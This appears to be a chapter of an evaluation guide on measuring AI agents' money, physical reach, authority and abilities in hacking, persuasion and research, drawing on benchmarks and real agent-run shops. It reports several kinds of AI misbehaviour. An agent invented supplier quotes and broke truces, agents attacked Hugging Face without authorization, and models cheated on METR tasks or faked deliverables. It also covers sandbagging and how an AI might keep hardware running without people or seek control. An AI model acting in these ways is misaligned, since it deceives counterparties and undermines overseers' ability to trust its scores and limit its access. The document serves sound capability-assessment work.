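The largest sum of money associated with an AI system is usually, by far, its developer's revenue. The research firm Sacra, citing Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.956 billion, with an operating loss of $567 million. The revenue pays for Anthropic's hardware and staff. A copy of Claude, the company's family of models, can spend some of that revenue only if somebody gives it the means.

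An agent's spending limit depends on its operator. In April 2026 the startup Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and put Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, in charge of it. According to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*, the company gave Luna a credit card and a budget of $100,000.

What an agent could earn and keep is the hardest sum to estimate:

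money kept = starting balance + income − running costs − refunds, fines and other claims − money that somebody takes back

Tests of earning ability mostly cover income and some of the running costs.

### Earnings in simulated and real shops

Andon Labs also built the best-known simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an agent running a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The agent has to order stock, set prices, and deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, adds that the agent starts with $500 and each run uses 60 to 100 million tokens.

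Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set the record in July 2026 with an average of $11,182, about 18 per cent of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy would make.

In a competitive version of the test, several agents trade at the same location and can email and pay one another. TechFeed reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first in the July round with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol still won after paying customers $655 in refunds across six competitive runs, while Opus 5 paid only $8.54.

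The simulation did not penalise Opus 5 for ignoring its customers. In real trade, a card company can reverse a payment and a supplier can sue, so the agent might not have been able to keep its whole balance. Motives also affect these scores. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that an earlier model behaved better than its predecessors but made less money. GPT-5.6 Sol paid refunds and still came first, but an assessor should record the instructions and restraints under which an agent earned its score.

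Real shops have been harder to run. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, run by an AI agent called Claudius. The shop lost money in the first phase. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius a web browser, customer-tracking software, and constant access to what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request. The shop rarely had a loss-making week after these changes.

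Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent titled chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Claudius remained easy to fool. Wall Street Journal reporters who tried out an AI-run machine talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

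Luna's shop is a harder test because it pays a commercial rent and serves the public. *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), from etailment, reports that after about five months the shop's revenue and its bill for AI use were each about $20,000, and a little over $60,000 of the budget was left. The AI bill alone had therefore used up the revenue. At that rate the bill would be $48,000 a year, 15 times the earlier estimate of $3,200 for a copy producing 10 tokens a second. That estimate left out the cost of the text that a copy reads.

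The remaining balance probably overstates how well the shop has done. If Luna began with $100,000, took in $20,000 and had $60,000 left, it spent about $60,000. The rent is $7,500 a month, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Five months' rent and the AI bill add up to $57,500, which would leave $2,500 for stock, wages, painting and shelves, so Andon Labs has almost certainly paid some of the costs from other funds.

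Luna estimates that the shop needs to make about $500 a day to break even, and it has taken in about $130. Luna made some simple mistakes, such as pricing a $25 book at $48 and once failing to schedule any staff, which kept the shop closed for three days. One shop is a small sample, though, and many human shopkeepers also lose money in their first months.

### Earnings from freelance work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests agents on 240 projects that real clients paid for, collected from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. The projects cover fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and paid $200, while the average payment was $633. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and count it as a success if a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

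When researchers released the index, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported success rates of 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

At these rates, Fable 5 may not earn enough to cover its computing costs. The testers let it use up to $150 of computing on each project. If it spent the full amount every time, each success would cost about $950. To break even, it would have to spend no more than about $100 per project, assuming that its successes paid the average price. The testers set the limit high enough that most projects would finish below it, so Fable 5's average spending could be above or below $100.

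A freelancer who delivered five bad jobs out of six would also soon run out of clients. An agent could protect its reputation by holding back poor work, but it would first have to recognise which work was poor. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human judges. In one case GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and only somebody who opened the 3D model would have noticed.

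An assessor also cannot predict earnings from a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. They finished in minutes some coding and digital art jobs that take people a long time, but failed at some that people do quickly, such as transcribing music.

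The index also leaves out physical work and dealing with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score would not show that AI could take over a whole profession. To earn money by itself, an agent would also have to find the client, agree on a price and settle any complaint.

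### Identity checks, banks and liability

Andon Labs, not Luna, had to sign the lease for the shop, one of the company's founders told USA Today. The company is also the legal employer of everyone who works there, and its own staff handle personnel matters. Courts do not generally treat an AI as a person who can own property, make a contract in its own name or be sued, and banks must verify their customers' identities. Any money that an agent "has" therefore legally belongs to somebody else, who can take it back.

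The owner may also have to pay for the agent's mistakes, which is a strong reason to supervise it. Andon Labs has stepped in several times because Luna overlooked employment law. In Project Vend, an employee asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its manager were ready to agree until another employee told them a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

None of these barriers is absolute. Somebody can lend an agent a name and an account, and people can hold cryptocurrency without a bank. But exchanges commonly check identity before they pay out ordinary money, and most landlords want rent paid in dollars. For each account or wallet, an assessor should record whose name it is in, who can freeze it, and how quickly they would notice a problem.

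### Robots, laboratories, vehicles, controls and hired people

A count of machines says little unless the assessor also knows what each can reach, how often it fails, and who can stop it.

| Actuator | Number and reach | Reliability | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Units, the tasks each can do, and where | Hours of work between human interventions | Staff on site, the owner, sometimes the maker |
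| Automated laboratories | Instruments, and experiments per week | Share of results that another laboratory can repeat | Laboratory staff, suppliers of materials |
| Vehicles | Vehicles the system can steer or book, their loads and range | Share of journeys completed without human help | The fleet operator, the police |
| Industrial controls | Valves, switches and motors that accept its commands | Share of commands that have the intended effect | Plant operators, and safety devices separate from the software |
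| Hired people | People who would accept the work, and their skills | Share of instructions they carry out correctly | The workers themselves, their employer, whoever pays them |

The widest survey of robots is Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026). It estimates that existing robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. Robots are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks, and if prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent. The survey does not cover how well a language model could direct robots.

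Vehicles are among the more promising actuators because robots can already do much of the job of driving. But an agent doesn't need to know how to drive if it can book a courier. In that case, the relevant number is how many couriers accept its bookings.

In an automated laboratory, the speed of experiments often limits the speed of research. A thousand copies of a model that share one instrument still have to wait for it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

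For industrial controls, the assessor should count only connections that accept commands, because many only send temperature or pressure readings. Some safety devices also work without software. For example, a mechanical relief valve opens at a set pressure regardless of the commands the control system sends.

Luna provides the most direct evidence about *hired people*. It advertised jobs, interviewed candidates by phone and hired two employees. It also found painters through the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them when they had finished, and it hired a contractor to build furniture and put up shelves. Money limits how much labor an agent can hire. At $20 an hour, Luna's remaining $60,000 would pay for 3,000 hours of work, or one full-time employee for about 18 months.

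### The objection that an AI has no body

An AI without a body can still get ordinary physical work done by directing people and machines from a distance. Luna, for example, got walls painted and shelves put up this way.

Luna's employees supply judgment as well as physical labor. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, in an interview that Slashdot quotes, that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignores requests to check something in the back because he does not want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also keeps asking him to remove a loose coaster, which he leaves in place because it is really a built-in electrical cover that Luna has misidentified in photographs.

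The painters had no reason to refuse a painting job. People may well refuse or report a job that looks illegal or dangerous, unless they do not know what it is for. Luna's success is therefore good evidence that an AI can get physical work done when nobody objects, but weak evidence that it could do so against opposition. Robots would not refuse the work, but somebody can usually turn them off.

### Running without human maintainers

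A harder problem for an AI without a body is keeping its own hardware running. The RAND team counted this among the requirements for causing extinction. How hard it is depends on how long the system has to last:

- For a day, a data centre may need only backup generators and the fuel in their tanks.
- For a month, it needs a working power grid or fresh fuel, and somebody to mend the cooling system.
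- For decades, it needs new chips, and therefore a chip factory and all the suppliers of that factory's machines, gases and chemicals.

The power supply might fail before the chips do. If 5 per cent of the working chips failed each year and nobody replaced any, about 60 per cent would still work after ten years, but a burnt-out electrical transformer could cut the power to all of them at once.

Anthropic lists general repair among the jobs in which today's robots can do little of the work, even in highly controlled environments. A power station also needs nearly all of its essential tasks done, so the average chance that robots can do a task can mislead. If a station depends on ten different physical tasks, and robots have an independent three-quarters chance of being able to do each one, the chance that they can do all ten is only about 6 per cent.

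Robots have improved slowly, each year becoming able to do about 2 per cent of the physical work they previously could not. At that rate, the quarter of physical tasks now beyond them would shrink to a fifth in ten years. Better AI could speed this up considerably, since the past rate reflects what human engineers achieved. The high price of robots would also matter less to a system that had no people to hire instead. It would still need enough robots, and they would have to be able to repair one another.

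An AI that wanted only control could still leave human staff to run the power stations. The staff would not have to share its aims, because they might work for their wages or to keep the electricity on in their own homes. But they would keep some power over the AI, because they could stop working.

### Permission, access and influence

An assessor has to separately measure an AI system's written permission, its technical access and its influence over the person who decides, because these can differ widely. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face used access that nobody had authorized.

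Luna shows how unreliable general descriptions of authority can be. Its founders say it has full autonomy apart from the lease. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the agent's voice, claims that it controls the bank account, purchasing, email, the phone system and hiring. But an SFGATE reporter, quoted by Slashdot, writes that people still have to rubber-stamp any decision it makes. Accounts of the earlier vending machines differ in the same way. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the premise as an agent running a business with no human input, but in Project Vend Anthropic withheld any means of payment so that a person would check every purchase.

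Particular decisions are more useful evidence of delegated authority. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. This was a serious decision about somebody's livelihood, but Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, and somebody had to remind it. Andon Labs, as the legal employer, could also have overruled it. Claudius had less authority. When it tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, an employee pointed out that it had no power to employ anyone and that the offer was below California's minimum wage.

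More agents may soon have as much authority as Luna. In September 2026 Andon Labs offered its platform, Pion, to other organisations as a research preview with a waiting list. Pion lets them hand a business over to agents with email, a phone, a web browser and banking.

Each kind of authority calls for different evidence:

- For written permission, the assessor reads the policy and notes any limits.
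- For technical access, she lists the system's accounts and passwords, and tries actions that ought to fail. If the limit is £200, she attempts a payment of £201.
- For influence, she mixes some bad requests in with the genuine ones, with the company's consent, and counts how many get approved.

Only an approver's responses to bad requests show whether she is checking. Most genuine requests deserve approval, so a high approval rate for them does not show that she is careless. If a manager approves 3 out of 20 bad requests, the best estimate of her approval rate for such requests is 15 per cent, but with so few trials the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 38 per cent.

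### A resource sheet for the office agent

The sheet below covers the invoice agent in Leeds for the working week given in its scope statement. All figures are invented. The confidence level is the assessor's estimate of the chance that the true value lies within the range.

| Resource | Range | Confidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2 × 10¹² to 10¹³ FLOP per second | 90% | Usage logs show 10 to 50 tokens a second |
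| Copies | 1 to 3 | 80% | It cannot start new instances, but those in Bristol and Cardiff might act on its emails |
| Algorithms | 5,000 to 15,000 tokens per invoice | 90% | Logs for 200 invoices |
| Knowledge | All invoices and staff records, and 0 to 3 working passwords | 70% | Access settings, and a search of some old emails |
| Money it can spend alone | £0 to £30,000 | 95% | The bank refused a trial payment of £201 and a 31st payment in one day |
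| Money it can spend with approval | £0 to £400,000 | 99% | Account balance |
| Money it could earn and keep | £0 to £500 | 80% | It has no customers, and no account outside the company's control |
| Physical means | No machines, and 0 to 10 paid jobs by couriers or tradespeople | 60% | List of suppliers, with no trial |
| Written authority | 30 payments a day of up to £200 each | 99% | Company policy |
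| Influence over the manager | She approves 3 to 38 per cent of bad requests | 70% | 3 of 20 trial requests approved |

A line can have a high confidence level and still be uninformative. The range for money with approval is almost certainly right because it runs from nothing to the whole account. The range for physical means is more informative but could easily be wrong, since nobody has checked whether a local courier would take instructions from the agent by email.

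Even at its slowest, the agent could process about 58 invoices a day, nearly twice as many as it is allowed to pay. Faster hardware would therefore not change how much it could misdirect, but changing the payment limit would.

The outcome in the scope statement was that more than £50,000 went to the wrong recipients. The agent could misdirect £30,000 without help, so it would need the manager to approve one bad payment of just over £20,000. If it tried once, the trials suggest a chance of between 3 and 38 per cent that she would approve the payment. Another 20 trials would narrow this range to between 6 and 30 per cent if she approved the same share of requests. But the assessor wrote the trial requests, and the agent might write more convincing ones.

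## Rating strategising, hacking, persuasion and research

The assessor of the Leeds office agent could read its payment limit in a policy and confirm it with a trial payment of £201. To find out how persuasive the agent is, she has to let it try to persuade somebody. The result will depend on choices she makes beforehand: what the agent asks for, whom she compares it with, how long it has, and what counts as success. Testing any ability involves choices like these, so two careful tests of the same model can produce very different ratings.

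### Setting up a test

The tasks should resemble steps the outcome would require. For the office agent, that means writing emails that ask a busy manager to approve a payment. Skill in debating tax policy would be weak evidence that the agent could get the payment approved.

A *human baseline* is how well people perform on the same tasks as an AI system, under the same conditions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the nonprofit pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, averaging about five years' experience, to attempt most of its tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. They also start with no knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer, who would usually be slower than somebody already working on it.

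The *budget* is the time, money and computation the system may use. A larger budget can greatly raise a score, so a rating is incomplete unless it includes the budget.

*Elicitation* means getting a system to perform as well as it can. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of tasks, fixes whatever causes needless failures, and then runs the agent on a separate, larger set. Keeping the sets apart prevents the testers from tuning the scaffold to the tasks they use to rate the agent.

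Poor elicitation can make a capable model look weak. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. Under that restriction, models like GPT-5.5 had a 50 per cent chance of answering questions that take people about three minutes. This kind of test can show what a model can work out without leaving a written trace, but it doesn't measure the model's full ability.

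The tester also has to decide whether to report the average result or the best of many attempts. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

An agent that succeeds 30 per cent of the time would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The chance of at least one success is relevant if failure has no consequences and somebody can recognise the success. The average success rate is more relevant if a single failure would alert a defender.

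In practice, attempts at the same task are rarely independent. METR looked at GPT-5's performance on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate would therefore be around 50 per cent, but repeated attempts could raise the share of tasks it solves at least once to only about 67 per cent. The formula for independent attempts, with *p* = 0.5, gives a 98 per cent chance of at least one success in six attempts, which is far too optimistic for tasks the agent can't do at all.

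### Long tasks

A *time horizon* puts a model's ability in units of human work. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by averaging the times of the people who completed it. It then gives the task to the AI agent six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

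Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance of completing a half-hour task, a 50 per cent chance with a two-hour task and a 20 per cent chance with an eight-hour one. Its 80 per cent time horizon is therefore half an hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task. Agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. METR wants tasks that are hard to divide, such as debugging a complicated program in which each repair exposes another fault, so solving a thousand one-hour problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task.

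*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. The trend is better supported than any individual value on the chart, particularly the recent ones.

One difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. If a model can do nearly every task in a test, the tester learns that its time horizon is long but can't tell how long it is. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

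Cheating makes the problem worse. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the answer depended on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
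| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. R&D World reported that METR had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated. Leaving out the cheating runs was not neutral, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed the data in November to account for tasks with few or no successful human attempts. Including this uncertainty made the confidence intervals 14 per cent wider. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours could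 be anything from 5 to 26 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, as expected if the errors affect all models alike. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used stronger people on harder tasks, which could also distort the doubling time.

Equal multiples on the chart may not be equally hard to achieve either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks take people with how difficult they were for 26 AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

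On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Performance continued to improve exponentially on some tasks, according to Newsroom America, but models were weaker where the work required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

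### Strategy against live opponents

Time horizons are useful evidence of how well an agent can keep to a plan over many steps, which is one part of strategising. They are poor evidence of the rest, because tasks such as fixing a faulty program don't involve an opponent who notices what the agent is doing and changes tactics.

There is no good general test of strategy against live opponents. A contest score depends on who else took part, and it can go out of date in weeks as opponents learn. Chess players deal with this by playing thousands of games against many opponents under fixed rules. A political campaign or a commercial rivalry has no fixed rules, lasts for months and happens only once, so nobody can measure how often the AI would win. A realistic trial on people who had not agreed to take part would also be unethical.

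Games that involve negotiation come closest to testing strategising. In 2022 Meta entered Cicero, an AI system, in an online league for Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and break alliances through private messages. In 40 games against people, it ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than once. But Meta had built Cicero for this game and trained it on records of earlier games, so the result is weak evidence about how a general-purpose model would do in an unfamiliar contest.

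The competitive vending-machine simulation tests general-purpose models only against one another, so a good score shows only that one model outsold a few others. An opponent's tactics also matter less when a system can't learn from them. In Epoch AI's board-game test, models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could write down lessons after each attempt but had not improved after 30 attempts.

An assessor can rate strategising by combining these results with long-task scores, but should give the rating a wide range. If the route to the outcome depends on outwitting a determined human opponent over months, "unknown" is more accurate than a number.

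### Hacking

Hacking is easier to test than strategy because the tester can build the target. A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network, cut off from real ones, where testers count how many steps of an attack an agent completes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built one where the full attack takes 32 steps and ends in control of a fictional company's network.

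Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) shows that a model's rating depends strongly on its token budget. With 10 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of 32 steps. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved models' results by up to 59 per cent and required no extra skill from the person running the test. The best single run reached step 22. In April 2026 the institute reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

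That model made only ten attempts, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for its chance of finishing runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulated company also had no staff defending it, and the agent paid no penalty for setting off alarms. These results are good evidence about small, weakly defended networks but much weaker evidence about a bank's network. They also predate the strongest models of late 2026, so they are better treated as a minimum for what AI systems can now do.

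The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents could also attack a real company. But it was an accident, not an experiment, so it gives no success rate or human baseline.

### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with five groups of people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

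The table shows each human group's effect in points on the agreement scale, after subtracting any change in the control group, and how much larger the AI's effect was.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
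| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research and some practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with their past conversations and the AI's alternatives | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The best persuader in each group of human experts won £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

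These points measure how far opinions moved, so a lead of 4.6 points does not mean that the AI won over 4.6 per cent more people. Hackenburg and colleagues report conversions separately. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell when a partner's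 claims were false.

The AI needed to tailor its arguments to each listener less than one might expect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about how much tailoring helps. One found that messages written to suit a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects.

The advantage also held when small amounts of real money were involved. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3p more than the control group, and those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 6.6p more than the control group.

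The effects mostly faded. When the researchers recontacted people from the first three experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested conversations between strangers who had agreed to take part and had little to lose. The office agent's manager knows the agent, is responsible for the company's money and may read only the first line of an email. A system that excels at producing arguments quickly may have no advantage if she doesn't read them. The trial with 20 bad requests is therefore better evidence of how well the agent could persuade her than the larger study is.

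### Research in AI

Research is difficult to score because the most important part is often choosing what to do. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced *shadow evaluations* to address this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an AI agent the central question of a good research paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade its work. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the question.

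They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each one, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credits for experiments, and web access. The authors scored the resulting papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering with almost no technical help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to fix only one fault, which was in the scaffold. This surprised the researchers' colleagues. Nine of 11 had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' opening ideas were also similar to the researchers' own.

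Their judgement was much worse. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours on the basis of small experiments, and neither started again when its approach failed. Other AI tools reviewed their work and pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

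Better elicitation helped only up to a point. In trial runs with the model's reasoning turned off, the papers were so poor that the researchers did not send them to the authors. More reasoning improved the writing and the use of earlier work, but the main weaknesses remained. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold had similar faults, except that this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving almost nothing for writing the paper.

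Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. METR's results in November make the finding more credible, because a different organisation using different tasks also found that judgement lagged behind coding. Agents with weak judgement when working alone can still be useful to researchers who supply the judgement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found that AI was already speeding up research there under human direction.

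### Research in a laboratory

Laboratory studies usually assess a person working with an AI model, because the model can't handle the equipment itself. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices with practical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models with their safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together represented a difficult procedure in virology. The assessors did not know which group had produced the results.

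Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to show that the models made people less likely to complete the tasks.

The trial does not show that the models were useless, either. So few people finished that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that combined results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers monitored.

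Part of the difficulty was getting good help from the models. They often gave wrong answers on the task that required exact genetic sequences, and novices would have had trouble noticing. Participants who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone do a delicate procedure can convey tacit skill that a written answer leaves out.

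The models in the trial dated from mid-2025, and newer ones might help more. The trial supplied a laboratory and materials, which someone working alone would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could enable.

### Uneven profiles

Together, these results show AI systems that can beat champion debaters in a text chat but can't tell when a research idea is worth another week of work. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

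An agent can also be uneven within a single ability. In research, it might be rated "as good as a professional" at running experiments but "well below" at choosing them, and its persuasion rating depends on whether it can write long messages. An assessor should therefore rate the parts of an ability separately when the evidence shows a large difference between them, even if the working list has only one line for that ability.

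Success at a hard task also doesn't guarantee success at an easy one. The agents in the shadow evaluations ran hundreds of experiments, but both of their papers exceeded the nine-page limit they had been told to follow. The rating for an untested ability should therefore stay blank.

A profile that shows a large gap in a system's abilities describes the system only at the time of the test. *Superintelligence 8* notes that strong skills in one field may let a system develop skills it lacks in others.

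### Hidden ability, withheld ability and cheating

A model may deliberately perform below its real level, which is called sandbagging. Testers can look for signs of it by comparing results under different instructions, checking the model's written reasoning, or seeing whether a little extra training suddenly raises the score, which would suggest that the model already had the ability. If the score doesn't jump, that is reassuring but not conclusive, since the testers may have used the wrong training.

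A developer may also withhold an ability. Kirgis and colleagues could not fairly test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research. Which version to rate depends on what the rating is for. A customer needs to know what the restricted version can do, but anyone assessing what would happen if a thief copied the weights, or if the developer used the model internally, needs a rating of the unrestricted version.

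Cheating raises a model's score without the skill that the test is meant to measure. METR searches for cheating using language models, keywords and manual review, and several people then check the suspicious runs. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes sense when testing whether the model can write a particular program. When estimating power, however, the cheating may be evidence of another ability. A model that tricks the scoring software has found and exploited a flaw in a computer system, and the systems of a real bank or laboratory may have flaws too. The assessor should count cheating as failure in the reported score, and also record how the model cheated as evidence about its hacking ability.

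Agents do not always cheat. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' logs and code and found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. The agents dropped attractive claims when experiments contradicted them. One difference may be that METR's tasks have automatic scorers that a model can try to fool, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations knew they would be reviewed on the quality of a paper.

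### From the test to the field

Test tasks are tidier than real work. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, but a program can pass every automatic test and still be work that colleagues would reject. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result.

The size of the gap is disputed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in those companies' real work than the benchmarks imply, and he thinks the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than projected from METR's chart.

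Real use is the right place to look for evidence of ability, but it distorts that evidence in some ways. People choose which tasks to give an AI and tend to give better models harder work, so success rates could stay flat even as ability rises. The tasks also lack a human baseline, because companies rarely pay a person to repeat work an AI has already done. Naam's evidence is a strong reason not to treat a time horizon as the amount of work an employee could hand over, but it doesn't establish how quickly the underlying ability is growing. Giving successive models the same sample of real tasks, and having people do some of them too, would measure that growth better.

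A test can also understate what a system can do in practice. Outside the test, the system may have more time, a person to help when it gets stuck, or a thousand copies trying different approaches. An assessor should list such differences and say whether each is likely to raise or lower the rating.

### Writing down the rating

A usable rating specifies the human group the system is compared with, the test conditions and the range of results. "Very persuasive" and "8 out of 10" include none of these. The entries below apply only to the systems tested in each study.

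| Ability | Rating | Main conditions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long software tasks | Succeeds half the time on work that takes a skilled newcomer to the project 5 to 40 hours | GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating counted as failure | Low |
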